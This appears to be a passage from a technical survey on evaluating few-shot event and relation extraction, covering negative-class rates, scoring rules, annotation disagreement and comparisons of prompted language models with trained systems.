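Few-shot TACRED changed the none-of-the-above rate and also made the negatives more varied, which can alter the false-positive rate. A sentence about a product launch is probably an easy negative for a system looking for attacks, but other negatives are harder. In an example from *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a model wrongly found a Conflict event in "Different parts of the strip saw conflicts today" because of the word "conflict". Sabo and colleagues examined 50 cases in which MNAV had chosen the wrong relation. In all of them, the test item and the support example had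 the same types of entity in the same order, such as a person and then a place.

Raising the share of text with none of the target relations to 97.5% on FewRel closed 35 points of the 50-point F1 gap between FewRel and TACRED with five labelled examples, and 33 of 63 points with one. Cutting FewRel's training data to the size of TACRED's lowered F1 by only 1.5 and 5 points. Including pronouns and common nouns made F1 much lower with five examples but slightly higher with one.

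The rate therefore seems to be the largest single cause, but the 33 and 35 points don't measure its arithmetic effect alone. Sabo and colleagues retrained the model at each rate, and training on more negatives may make a model predict relations less often, which changes both its recall and its false-positive rate. The rest of the gap could come from varied negatives, the move from Wikipedia to news, or the relations themselves.

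An experiment that separates the two effects needs one fixed system, with the same support set, prompt and decision threshold throughout. It also needs one set of target events and two sets of negatives, one from other relations or event types in the schema and one drawn at random from ordinary text. The tester measures the false-positive rate on each set and then calculates F1 at both none-of-the-above rates. Suppose that recall is 90% and the system wrongly labels 5% of the first set and 8% of the second:

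| Negatives | F1 at 50% none of the above | F1 at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|
| From the same schema (5% false positives) | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| From ordinary text (8% false positives) | 0.91 | 0.36 |

In this invented case, the harder negatives lowered the score by 0.01 at the lower rate but by 0.11 at the higher one. A balanced test can therefore make two systems look equally good even though one would raise far more false alarms in use.

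Deliberately difficult negatives don't solve this problem. *From Single- to Cross-Document* (2026) asks models to pick the valid triggers from three to six candidates, some of which imitate typical annotation errors. This tests fine distinctions, but the false-positive rate on these difficult negatives is probably much higher than on ordinary words.

### Language models on few-shot TACRED

Chakma and colleagues tested four small open models on few-shot TACRED with one example per relation, after excluding another dataset that models had probably seen in pretraining. They asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of the five relations, but first had the model check whether the marked phrases were of the right type, such as a person and a city. This check ruled out 86% of the candidate relations.

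| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 11.9 | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.7 | 17.8 | 22.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 25.3 | 51.3 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.6 | 40.3 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-14B with four extra examples | 39.4 | 39.4 | 39.4 |

The extra examples needed no human labels. The model wrote some of them, and the researchers retrieved others from web text by searching for sentences with a similar structure. The best F1 was 39.4, about three times MNAV's 12.4 in the same one-example setting. The system still missed most of the relations, and most of its positive answers were wrong.

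At a none-of-the-above rate of 97%, the formula gives Qwen3-14B a false-positive rate of at most 2.7%, based on its precision and recall without extra examples. If half the items were negatives, its precision could be as high as 94%, but its F1 would still be no more than about 56 because its recall is only 40%. The high none-of-the-above rate makes the score much worse, but the model would also do poorly on a balanced test.

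*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) tested larger models on the original TACRED, where 78.6% of cases have none of the target relations and the system chooses among all 41. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 53.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 44.5, both with no examples and default reasoning settings. A version of Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned on several relation datasets, including TACRED, reached 69.4. GPT-5.4 scored only 64.9 on NYT11, which has 24 relations and no "none" category, so negatives aren't the only difficulty. Newer models have since replaced both commercial ones.

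### Restating a score for another event rate

A developer doesn't need a test set with the same none-of-the-above rate as the user's text. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, recommend measuring recall and the false-positive rate on whatever test items are available, then putting the user's event rate into the formula. If a paper reports only precision P, recall and the event rate, a reader can first recover the false-positive rate:

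f = πR(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

F1 alone isn't enough, because many combinations of precision and recall give the same F1.

Brabec and colleagues also suggest plotting F1 against the event rate, because the ranking of two systems can change with the rate. For example, a more cautious system than the one above, with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, has a lower F1 when half the items are negatives (0.75 against 0.92) but a higher F1 when 97.5% are negatives (0.67 against 0.47). A developer could therefore determine which system scores higher by choosing the event rate.

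The restated score is only as accurate as the estimate of the false-positive rate. If a system wrongly labels five of a test's 100 negatives as target events, the Wilson interval for the false-positive rate runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. With recall fixed at 90%, precision would be between 89% and 98% on a balanced test, and between 17% and 52% if 97.5% of the examples were negatives. Even with no false positives among the 100 negatives, the interval's upper limit is 3.7%, which would mean a precision of only 38% with 97.5% negatives.

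Testers therefore need many negatives, and they shouldn't discard any to match a particular rate. Brabec and colleagues showed this with an image classifier for one kind of lizard, which appeared in 0.1% of the images. They wanted to know its precision at a rate of 1%. When they discarded negatives at random to reach that rate, 5,000 images remained, and the results varied considerably over 30 repetitions. They avoided this source of error by keeping all the images and applying the formula.

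### When restating fails

The formula assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the mix of items changes. Medical researchers have long known that these rates can change too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains that a test developed on hospital patients with a suspected disease typically finds a smaller share of true cases when doctors use it to screen the general population, but gives fewer false alarms per healthy person.

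Something similar could happen with text. If a team builds its test from articles that mention "ransomware", many of the negatives will be near misses, such as advice on preventing attacks. Ordinary company documents contain fewer of these, so the formula would predict too many false alarms. But those documents may also describe real attacks less explicitly, which would lower recall, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

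The calculation is harder when there are several event types. A system that mistakes data breaches for ransom attacks will have lower precision on ransom attacks wherever breaches are common, even if the overall none-of-the-above rate stays the same. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that averaging precision over categories doesn't remove this dependence. It suggests recalculating the score as if all categories were equally common, which makes datasets easier to compare but doesn't predict performance on a user's text. To predict that, the team needs to know how often the system confuses each pair of types and how common each type is.

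The false-positive rate and the none-of-the-above rate in a calculation also have to use the same unit, such as sentences or words. If one sentence in ten contains a single trigger and sentences average 20 words, the none-of-the-above rate is 90% for sentences but 99.5% for words.

Finally, no formula can help if every test sentence contains an event. One of Parekh and colleagues' event detection prompts tells the model to return an empty list when a sentence contains no events, but a tester can't tell whether a model does this reliably without including such sentences. The cybersecurity team could add a few thousand randomly chosen sentences from its own documents. It could also run the system on those documents and check a random 100 of the items it labels as events. If 32 are right, precision is about 32%, give or take 9 points. This estimate requires no assumption about the false-positive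 rate, but it doesn't show how many events the system missed.

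## How much do scoring rules and annotation guidelines change the result?

To check 100 items by hand, the security team needs a rule for what counts as right. In the sentence "The clinic paid after a ransomware attack locked its files," the annotators might mark "attack" as the trigger of a RansomAttack event, while the system marks "locked" and gives it the same type. The system has found the event, but the usual scoring rule counts "locked" as a false alarm and "attack" as a miss, so the system's F1 on this sentence is zero.

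A different definition of an event can have the same effect. Parekh and colleagues label events that a sentence mentions even if it does not say they happened, such as a demonstration that should not take place. The guidelines in *From Single- to Cross-Document* exclude events that appear only in advice, plans, hypothetical statements or metaphors, so such a label would be an error there. A system that learned one convention would lose points on a dataset that follows the other, however well it understood the text. The cybersecurity team would have to decide whether to label the encryption in "The group threatened to encrypt the files" as an event.

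### Exact-match and looser scoring

Exact match accepts a trigger only if it has the same words in the same position as the annotated one. The table applies several looser rules to two wrong answers for the clinic sentence, where the annotated trigger is "attack".

| Rule | What it accepts | "ransomware attack" | "locked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The same words in the same position | No | No |
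| Narrow relaxed match | The whole annotated trigger plus at most two extra words | Yes | No |
| Head-word match | The same main word | Yes | No |
| Embedding similarity | Words whose embeddings are close enough | Probably | Depends on the threshold |
| Judge | Anything that a person or language model considers correct in context | Probably | Probably |
| Type only | The right event type, whatever the trigger | Yes | Yes |

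Li and colleagues also describe a rule for arguments that accepts any phrase referring to the same person or thing as the annotated one. *SEOE* (2025), a framework for detecting events without a fixed list of types, ignores word positions, partly because generative models can't output them reliably.

Even the narrow relaxed rule can change scores considerably. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied it in *CMNIE* to Chinese military news with seven event types, giving the models the schema but no examples.

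| Model | Exact-match F1 | Relaxed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.3 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.4 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.7 | 50.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 24.2 | 29.9 |

Llama was slightly behind the largest Qwen model under exact match but 6.6 points ahead under the relaxed rule. GLM gained much less from the relaxed rule, so extra words were evidently not its main problem. Newer models also had low exact-match scores, with 39.4 for GPT-5.1 and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Perfect scores would be unrealistic, since ten trained annotators who independently labelled the same 500 items had an average exact-match F1 of only 87.4 against each other on triggers and types.

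### Different results from the same dataset

Researchers can also get different scores from the same dataset because they prepare the data or count the answers differently. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 116 event extraction papers, published at four conferences between 2015 and 2022, in *The Devil is in the Details*. They also re-ran eight models on ACE05 to measure how much these choices change the scores.

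Before using ACE05, researchers run a script that splits the text into sentences and words and selects which annotations to keep. The three most common scripts produced 5,055, 5,311 and 5,349 triggers from the same English text. The script that produced the fewest left out every trigger of more than one word. In 61% of the papers, the researchers neither named a script nor released their own. When Peng and colleagues changed only the script, trigger F1 changed by between −6.3 and +4.7 points. Scores were generally highest on the version with the most triggers, so a model tested on that version could look several points better than an equally good one tested on another.

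Models also differ in the answers they can give. Some choose a label for each candidate on a fixed list, while others can mark any stretch of text or write their answer freely. If the annotators marked "Chief Executive" and a model outputs "as Chief Executive of", the scoring program needs a rule for whether to accept it. It also needs a rule for when a model outputs "Twitter" without indicating which of two mentions is meant. Peng and colleagues applied one set of rules to all the models, discarding any answer that didn't exactly match a candidate. This raised trigger F1 by 0.1 to 1.3 points and changed argument F1 by −2.6 to +2.3 points.

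Pipeline evaluation made a much larger difference. In normal use, a system first finds the triggers and then looks for each event's arguments, so a wrong trigger leads to wrong arguments. But about 95% of the papers that dealt only with arguments gave the model the annotators' triggers. When Peng and colleagues used predicted triggers instead, the argument F1 of seven models fell by 10 to 20 points. The gap between models could also shrink. DMBERT scored 67.2 and BERT+CRF 64.3 with the annotators' triggers, but they scored 47.2 and 47.1 with predicted triggers.

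These differences can change rankings. Text2Event ranked sixth of seven models on the published trigger scores, but third when Peng and colleagues evaluated all seven in the same way. A developer who copies a rival's score from an earlier paper may therefore be comparing two evaluation methods as well as two systems.

### The multimedia event extraction audit

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Challenges in Multimedia Event Extraction* (Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger effects in a task that combines events in text with events in pictures. It examines 15 studies that used M2E2, a benchmark of 245 news documents with eight event types. M2E2 has no training data, so researchers train on ACE05 and a separate set of labelled images, and the benchmark therefore tests transfer.

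Seeberger and colleagues designed a strict evaluation and trained simple models for it. They then introduced one questionable practice at a time and averaged the results over three runs.

| Evaluation | Event F1, text | Event F1, images |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| Adding the source datasets' development examples to training | 39.0 | 38.7 |
| Correcting predictions with test-set annotations | 52.3 | not applicable |
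| Using a revised mapping from image labels to event types | not applicable | 44.4 |
| Testing only on items that contain an event | 66.2 | 67.4 |

Some studies trained models on about 100,000 images and others on 75,000. This makes the comparison unfair, but the extra data made little difference here.

Correcting the predictions mattered much more. ACE05 and M2E2 follow different annotation conventions, so many studies used a script that adjusts predictions to fit M2E2's test annotations. For example, it deletes every event whose trigger is "deadly". The simple model predicted 3,969 events in the text, and the script removed 1,636 false alarms. Nobody could do this with new documents, because it requires the answers. However, a system might have learned some of the same corrections legitimately from an M2E2 support set.

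Removing items without events produced the largest gains, because it left only 1,086 of the 6,167 sentences and so eliminated most opportunities for false alarms. A looser rule, which accepted an argument attached to the wrong event of the right type, also raised argument F1 in text from 21.9 to 28.3. The argument scores in *TextEE* (2023) also show that the effect of such a rule varies between datasets.

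Seeberger and colleagues then re-tested published systems. In the full task, a system must find an event in the text and link it to the same event in a picture. On this task, X-MTL's event F1 fell from 65.6 under its original evaluation to 8.8 under the strict one, and SSGPF's fell from 61.0 to 15.4. Scores fell partly because the task was harder, since systems in the strict test must search all possible pairs of sentences and images. In the original tests, systems were often given the matching pairs, or the pairs that didn't match were left out. A user's documents wouldn't be matched or filtered in this way.

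### One doubtful label among five

A few doubtful labels make little difference to an event type with hundreds of test mentions. They can transform the score for a type with five. Suppose a system finds all five ransom attacks in a test and marks a reasonable trigger for each:

| The annotators' labels | Correct | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five match the system's | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
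| They overlooked one attack | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| They chose a different word for one attack | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| They chose a different word for two attacks | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 |

Choosing a different word lowers the score more than overlooking an attack, because it counts as both a false alarm and a miss. One such label lowers F1 by 20 points here, but would lower it by 1 point if the type had 100 mentions. If the developer reports macro-F1 over eight types, the same label lowers the overall score by 2.5 points.

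Disagreements of this kind are probably common. In Yu and colleagues' data, two annotators' labels matched about 87.4% of the time. If disagreements are independent, two annotators would disagree on at least one of five mentions about 49% of the time (1 − 0.874⁵). Experts resolved many such cases before the dataset's release, but a small team may have only one annotator and so never discover them.

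An ambiguous guideline can affect several mentions at once. Suppose two of the five "attacks" are only threats, and the system marks just the other three. If the guidelines exclude threats, its F1 is 1.00. If they include threats, it has missed two of five, and its F1 is 0.75. Labelling more text under the same guidelines wouldn't remove this difference. Confidence intervals don't account for it either, because the usual formulas assume that the labels are correct. Labelling errors also affect the support set. If it has five examples of a type, one wrong label affects a fifth of the examples the system can learn that type from.

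*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) measured how much the choice of labels matters in a larger dataset, where annotators marked personal information in six languages. One annotator's work had an F1 of 91.6 when scored against the dataset's official labels and 86.7 against labels from expert reviewers. On the 350 Hindi texts, the difference was 7.6 points.

Part of this effect arises because Kulshreshtha and colleagues were scoring the first annotator's work, and the official labels nearly always followed that annotator when the two annotators disagreed and nobody reviewed the case. Most disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended. When both annotators marked the same phrase, they gave it the same type at least 95% of the time. The study did not test events or model output, so the effect could be larger or smaller for those.

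### Does exact match understate language models?

Many researchers think that low exact-match scores make language models look worse than they are. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of event detection in Bangla, cautions that strict scoring may disadvantage generative models because they can find the right event but mark the wrong words. Others worry that looser scoring accepts real mistakes.

*Beyond Exact Match* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to judge, for each text, which of a system's predictions were correct and, separately, which of the annotated triggers the system had found. These judgements gave the precision and recall for a new F1 score. Newer models have since replaced all the language models in the table.

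| System | Exact-match F1 | F1 with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tagprime-C, trained on event data | 78.3 | 89.9 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 32.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o, eight examples | 37.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 16.7 | 62.2 |

Scoring with the judge instead of exact match reduced GPT-4o's deficit to Tagprime-C from about 46 points to 26 when GPT-4o had no examples. GPT-4o was partly judging its own work, but Llama gained even more, so bias towards its own answers can't explain the whole effect. The remaining 26-point gap suggests that exact match wasn't the only reason for the low scores.

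Lu and colleagues had three people check a sample of answers that exact match had rejected. For predicted triggers, they accepted about 71% of these answers, so exact match agreed with them only 28.6% of the time. The judge agreed with them 78.3% of the time, and they agreed with each other 89.1% of the time.

Many of the accepted answers had harmless extra or missing words. Others were events that the annotators hadn't labelled, such as "swallowed" in a sentence about Yahoo buying Broadcast.com. That omission looks like an oversight. But a judge without the guidelines may also accept threats or metaphors that the annotators left out deliberately, and then the looser score overstates the system's performance.

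Studies of arguments show that judges can err in both directions. *REGen* (Sharif, Gatto and colleagues, 2025) accepted exact matches first, then close ones, and sent the rest to GPT-4o. This raised language models' average F1 by 23.9 points across six datasets, even after a deduction for the judge's errors. Serious errors included treating a 14 mg dose as equivalent to a 6 mg dose, and 18 April as equivalent to 20 April. People who checked samples of the judge's decisions found false matches in 7% to 16% of them, depending on the dataset.

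By contrast, the GPT-4o judge in *BEMEAE* (Fane, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) was too strict. On the news dataset RAMS, *BEMEAE* applied simple rules to allow for harmless differences and had people re-examine 500 of the remaining errors. This raised the F1 of nine systems by 6 to 15 points and moved one of them, BART-Gen, from seventh place to second. When GPT-4o replaced the people, every system scored 1 to 3 points lower, though the ranking hardly changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4o's agreement with people was only 0.43, compared with 0.84 between two people.

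The choice of human raters also matters when testers check a model used as a judge. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one model's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 for the experts, but between 0.03 and 0.07 for the crowdworkers. For event detection, the relevant raters are probably people who know the guidelines or will use the output.

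On balance, exact match understates how many events language models find, but the problem isn't specific to them. In Sharif and colleagues' results, BERT, a much older model that copies its answers from the text, gained about 24.5 points on average, roughly as much as the language models. It had been trained on general question answering, not on the event datasets. Tagprime-C, which had been trained on event data, gained only 11.6 points in Lu and colleagues' study. Exact match therefore seems to underrate any system that hasn't learned the annotators' conventions. Few-shot systems usually haven't, because five examples can't demonstrate every convention. The gains for arguments are probably larger than those for triggers would be, since arguments are longer and their boundaries can vary more.

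The right rule depends on what the user needs. A security team that wants to know which reports describe a ransom attack can ignore the trigger word and score only the event type of each report. If its software passes dates or ransom amounts to another program, the team needs a rule that distinguishes 18 April from 20 April. The developer can apply both kinds of scoring to the same output with little extra work, and the difference shows how much of a low score comes from the choice of words.

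## What have these tests found about language models?

Preprocessing and scoring rules can change a score by 10 points or more, so the most reliable comparisons are between systems that one team ran on the same data in the same way. In most of these comparisons, prompted language models did worse than much smaller models trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples from the target dataset. The results are more mixed when the trained model learned from a different dataset or from different event types. Most of the language models tested are now out of date.

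### A few labels per event type

In 2023, Ma and colleagues compared 12 event detection methods, including a plain fine-tuned classifier and ChatGPT with examples in its prompt. In the main test, the methods had no labelled source data and learned from 2, 5 or 10 examples per event type before labelling the full test set. This is pretraining transfer, because anything else a model had learned came from its pretraining. The datasets were ACE05, MAVEN and ERE, another news collection. Each figure below is the average F1 over ten support sets, with the standard deviation in brackets.

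| Dataset | Examples per type | Fine-tuned classifier | ChatGPT | Combined prototype method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE05 | 2 | 33.3 (4.4) | 38.9 (3.0) | 46.0 (4.6) |
| ACE05 | 5 | 42.5 (4.6) | 34.3 (1.2) | 54.4 (2.6) |
| ACE05 | 10 | 48.2 (1.5) | 36.7 (0.8) | 56.7 (1.5) |
| MAVEN | 2 | 40.8 (4.7) | 22.1 (1.0) | 49.5 (1.7) |
| MAVEN | 5 | 52.1 (0.7) | 22.7 (0.3) | 54.7 (0.8) |
| MAVEN | 10 | 55.7 (0.2) | 23.9 (0.7) | 57.8 (1.2) |
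| ERE | 2 | 32.9 (2.1) | 24.2 (3.3) | 38.8 (2.4) |
| ERE | 5 | 39.8 (2.9) | 26.0 (0.7) | 45.5 (2.8) |
| ERE | 10 | 43.6 (1.7) | 25.5 (1.7) | 48.4 (2.6) |

ChatGPT beat the fine-tuned classifier only on ACE05 with two examples per type, by 5.6 points on average. If the two scores vary independently, the difference for a single support set has a standard deviation of √(3.0² + 4.4²) ≈ 5.3 points, so a researcher who tested only one support set would find the classifier ahead about 15% of the time. The classifier's 18.7-point lead on MAVEN is far too large for the choice of support set to reverse.

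Two examples per type comes to about 66 labels for ACE05, which has 33 types, and about 336 for MAVEN, which has 168. Ma and colleagues suggest that the larger total helped the classifier on MAVEN, while ChatGPT had to choose among five times as many types. Going from two to ten examples per type raised the classifier's score by 15 points on ACE05 and slightly lowered ChatGPT's. The researchers did not search for the best prompt or the best way to choose examples, so these results show what a simple prompt achieved with a model from early 2023.

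Prototype methods did best overall. They store one or more reference embeddings for each event type and assign each word the type whose reference is closest. Ma and colleagues combined the most useful features of five such methods, taking references from both the names of the event types and the labelled examples. The combined method's F1 was on average 2.7 points higher than that of existing methods. They chose its features through experiments on the same three datasets, so this gain may be slightly overstated.

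A second test measured class transfer, in which methods first train on plentiful labels for some of a dataset's event types and then learn the others from a few examples. ChatGPT wasn't included. The first stage generally helped prototype methods on ACE05 and MAVEN, but it made most of them worse on ERE, especially with two or five examples per type. When the first stage used an unsuitable method, some systems did worse than they would have with no source data.

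### Prompted models against fully trained ones

*TextEE* re-ran 14 event extraction methods on 16 datasets, using the same preprocessing and five splits of each dataset. Each method was tested on the same dataset it was trained on, so this part involved no transfer. No method was best at event detection on every dataset. Tests on ACE05 alone would have made DyGIE++ and AMR-IE look equally good, with trigger-classification F1 of 71.3 and 71.1, but on CASIE they scored 44.7 and 70.8.

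The researchers also prompted five language models on 250 documents from each dataset, with 2 to 64 examples in the prompt. The scores are averages over the datasets.

| System | Trigger identification F1 | Trigger classification F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OneIE, fully trained | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| TagPrime-C, fully trained | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 2 examples | 30.4 | 10.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 64 examples | 37.5 | 14.6 |
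| GPT-3.5-turbo, 16 examples | 35.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, 6 examples | 32.2 | 12.4 |

When the language models marked the right word, they gave it the wrong type more than half the time, whereas the trained systems rarely did. The language models also tended to predict too many events. But the trained systems had thousands of labels for some datasets, so the comparison can't show which approach would be better for a team with only 40 labels.

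By 2025, prompted models had improved considerably. Parekh and colleagues tested them with no labelled examples, another case of pretraining transfer. Their method splits the task into three steps:

1. The model lists every event it can find in the text and names each one in its own words, without seeing the schema.
2. It matches these events to the schema's types and drops any that don't fit. A program restricts its output to valid types and to words that occur in the text.
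3. It checks each remaining answer and rejects those it judges wrong.

On ACE05, Llama 3 70B found 77.5% of the triggers in the first step, but only 15.5% of the words it marked were triggers. After all three steps, its recall was 62.5% and its precision 52.8%. With a single prompt for everything, its precision was slightly higher (57.2%) but its recall was much lower (46.5%).

The next table compares GPT-4o's trigger-classification scores using this method with the best score by any fully trained system on the same dataset in *TextEE*.

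| Dataset | Subject | Event types | GPT-4o, no labels | Best fully trained system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE05 | News | 33 | 54.9 | 71.3 | 16.4 |
| SPEED | Epidemics, social media | 7 | 37.3 | 66.4 | 29.1 |
| MAVEN | General | 168 | 32.2 | 66.1 | 33.9 |
| GENIA | Biomedicine | 9 | 35.4 | 72.4 | 37.0 |
| FewEvent | General | 100 | 28.4 | 65.6 | 37.2 |
| CASIE | Cybersecurity | 5 | 16.7 | 70.8 | 54.1 |

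The gaps are approximate because Parekh and colleagues, who used the data and evaluation set-up from *TextEE*, tested on a sample of 250 items per dataset. Picking the best of up to ten trained systems each time also slightly favours them. Even so, the gaps range from 16 to 54 points, too widely for one number to summarise. The gap is largest on CASIE, which has the fewest event types, so the number of types doesn't explain the variation. The mismatch in trigger words described earlier probably explains much of the gap on CASIE, because a trained system can learn the annotators' choices.

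The three-step method helped some models more than others. Compared with the better of two main prompting methods, it raised the average trigger-classification F1 from 15.9 to 20.4 for Llama 3 8B and from 28.3 to 32.8 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 32.0 to 34.2 for GPT-4o and from 21.4 to 22.7 for GPT-3.5-turbo. On GENIA and SPEED, GPT-4o did better with the single prompt.

### When the labels come from elsewhere

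A developer without target labels can still train a system on another dataset, but in the tests by Parekh and colleagues this usually did worse than prompting a large language model. As described earlier, Llama 3 70B outperformed DEGREE. The 34-billion-parameter version of GoLLIE, another such system, had an average trigger-classification F1 of 11.7 on GENIA, SPEED and CASIE, while the three-step method reached 28.0 with Llama 3 70B and 18.6 with the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

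Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for event arguments. Two of their three tests measured class transfer, and the third, from RAMS to WikiEvents, combined class and domain transfer. The scores are F1 over all roles.

| System | RAMS to RAMS | RAMS to WikiEvents | WikiEvents to WikiEvents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.6 | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 24.4 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
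| DEEIA, trained on seen types | 38.0 | 5.1 | 22.5 |
| Bart-Gen, trained on seen types | 38.5 | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 45.8 | 32.4 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the best scores of the seven prompted models, but Bart-Gen, a far smaller trained model, beat it by at least 14 points in every test. Several differences in design could explain why trained systems did better than prompted models here but worse in event detection. An argument's boundaries are harder to guess than a one-word trigger's, and only exact matches counted here. The trained systems had learned the annotators' habits, and in two of the three tests they had learned them from the same dataset as the test examples. Many roles also appeared in both the training and test schemas. The prompted models received fairly simple prompts, and no program kept their answers within the text.

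The studies also found different effects from asking models to reason step by step. When Zhang and colleagues did this, nearly all the scores fell. DeepSeek-V3's, for example, went from 22.0 to 15.2 on the first test. In event detection, the same kind of instruction raised Llama 3 70B's average from 25.8 to 30.9 with a single prompt. Since the tasks, models and prompts all differed, neither result settles whether reasoning helps event extraction in general.

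DEEIA's performance relative to Bart-Gen depended on the kind of transfer tested. It scored within a point of Bart-Gen on new event types from RAMS, but only 5.1 on WikiEvents, where Bart-Gen scored 28.5. A developer who tested only within RAMS would not have seen this gap.

In the method that did best, a language model writes training documents for the unseen types, and Bart-Gen checks them by calculating how probable the stated arguments are. Reinforcement learning then trains both models further, using this probability as the reward. At first, many generated documents left roles empty, because an empty role is easy to predict and so earned a high reward. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for documents whose share of empty roles was far from the share in the real training data. Without this penalty, F1 on the RAMS-to-WikiEvents test fell from 32.4 to 29.0.

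Their scores may be slightly too high. They trained for five rounds with each of three random seeds and averaged the scores from the best round of each run. F1 peaked after one or two rounds and then declined. If they picked the best round by its test score, the average is inflated, just as a score is when only the best of ten prompts is reported.

### Lost robustness or a harder target?

A system trained on news may do worse on cybersecurity reports because it hasn't adapted to them, or because the reports are harder for any system. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use two measures to tell these apart. Let SS be the score of a system trained and tested on the source domain, TT the score of one trained and tested on the target domain, and ST the score of one trained on the source and tested on the target. Then

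source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

Most studies report only the source drop. Subtracting one equation from the other shows what it includes:

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The last term is the difference in difficulty between the two domains, as measured by systems trained on each. The example below uses the numbers from Calderon and colleagues and adds domains from event detection.

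| Trained on | Tested on | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Cybersecurity | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| News | Forum posts | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| Forum posts | News | 70 | 90 | 85 | −15 | 5 |
| Forum posts | Cybersecurity | 70 | 80 | 85 | −15 | −5 |

The system trained on news loses 15 points on each of the other two domains. On cybersecurity reports, it loses 10 of those points because the text is harder and only 5 because it was trained on a different domain. On forum posts, it does better than a system trained on forum posts, so there is no sign that it failed to adapt. The system in the third row gains 15 points when it moves to news, but still scores 5 points lower than a system trained on news would.

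Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 models. Their seven tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions and writing summaries, but not event detection. Each task had five or six domains, such as book reviews and kitchen goods reviews. The domains had equal amounts of training data so that each could serve as source or target. They tested both fine-tuned models and language models with a few examples in the prompt. For the prompted models, the examples came from the source domain.

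Fine-tuned and prompted models both did worse after a change of domain, but the prompted models' scores fell less. Every task had some difficult shifts. Fine-tuned models did better within a domain, but prompted models often scored higher than them across domains. This agrees with the comparison between Llama 3 and DEGREE, although the tasks are different. More training data or more examples in the prompt improved scores both within and across domains, but could slightly widen the gap between within-domain and cross-domain scores.

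In many shifts, the two drops had opposite signs, and a large source drop often meant only that the target domain was harder. Calderon and colleagues also found that tests built from deliberately difficult items tend to exaggerate the loss of robustness. The choice of measure matters a great deal for a single shift, such as news to cybersecurity, but it doesn't affect an average over every pair of domains, because each domain is the source as often as it is the target and the differences in difficulty cancel out.

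Measuring the target drop requires enough labelled target data to train a comparison system. A few-shot developer doesn't have this much, though the maker of a benchmark might. The result also depends on how much target data the comparison system gets. If it were trained on only 40 labelled examples, it would probably score badly, and the target drop would then be small or negative even if the transferred system had adapted poorly.

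### Guidelines and a new schema

At least one study of event detection reports enough scores to calculate both drops. In *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines*, Srivastava, Pati and Yao (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either ACE05 or RichERE (which Ma and colleagues call ERE) and tested it on both. Both datasets consist of news, so mainly the schema changed. RichERE makes finer distinctions, such as splitting ACE05's Transport type into transport of people and transport of objects.

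Some models were trained with annotation guidelines in the prompt and others without. GPT-4o wrote the guidelines for each event type from 10 examples of the type and 15 sentences that didn't contain it. In the runs below, the training data paired each sentence with 15 randomly chosen event types that it didn't contain, so that the model learned when to return nothing. All scores are F1 for trigger classification.

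| Trained on | Tested on | Guidelines | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE05 | RichERE | No | 84.2 | 42.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 5.1 |
| ACE05 | RichERE | Yes | 80.8 | 75.4 | 64.9 | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| RichERE | ACE05 | No | 42.3 | 84.2 | 44.1 | −1.8 | 40.1 |
| RichERE | ACE05 | Yes | 75.4 | 80.8 | 64.0 | 11.4 | 16.8 |

Without guidelines, the model trained on ACE05 scored 47 points lower on RichERE than on ACE05. This drop overstates how badly the model transferred, because a model trained on RichERE itself scored only 5 points higher on RichERE. The model trained on RichERE scored slightly higher on ACE05 than on RichERE, but still 40 points below the model trained on ACE05.

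The second row also shows that a "harder" target may be hard only for a particular training method. Guidelines raised the score of the model trained on RichERE from 42.3 to 75.4, so the dataset wasn't the main obstacle.

Srivastava and colleagues found that guidelines helped a model trained on ACE05 transfer to RichERE, raising its score from 37.2 to 64.9. They report that this model beat one trained on RichERE by more than 22 points, but the RichERE model had no guidelines. The transferred model scored 10.5 points below a model trained on RichERE with guidelines.

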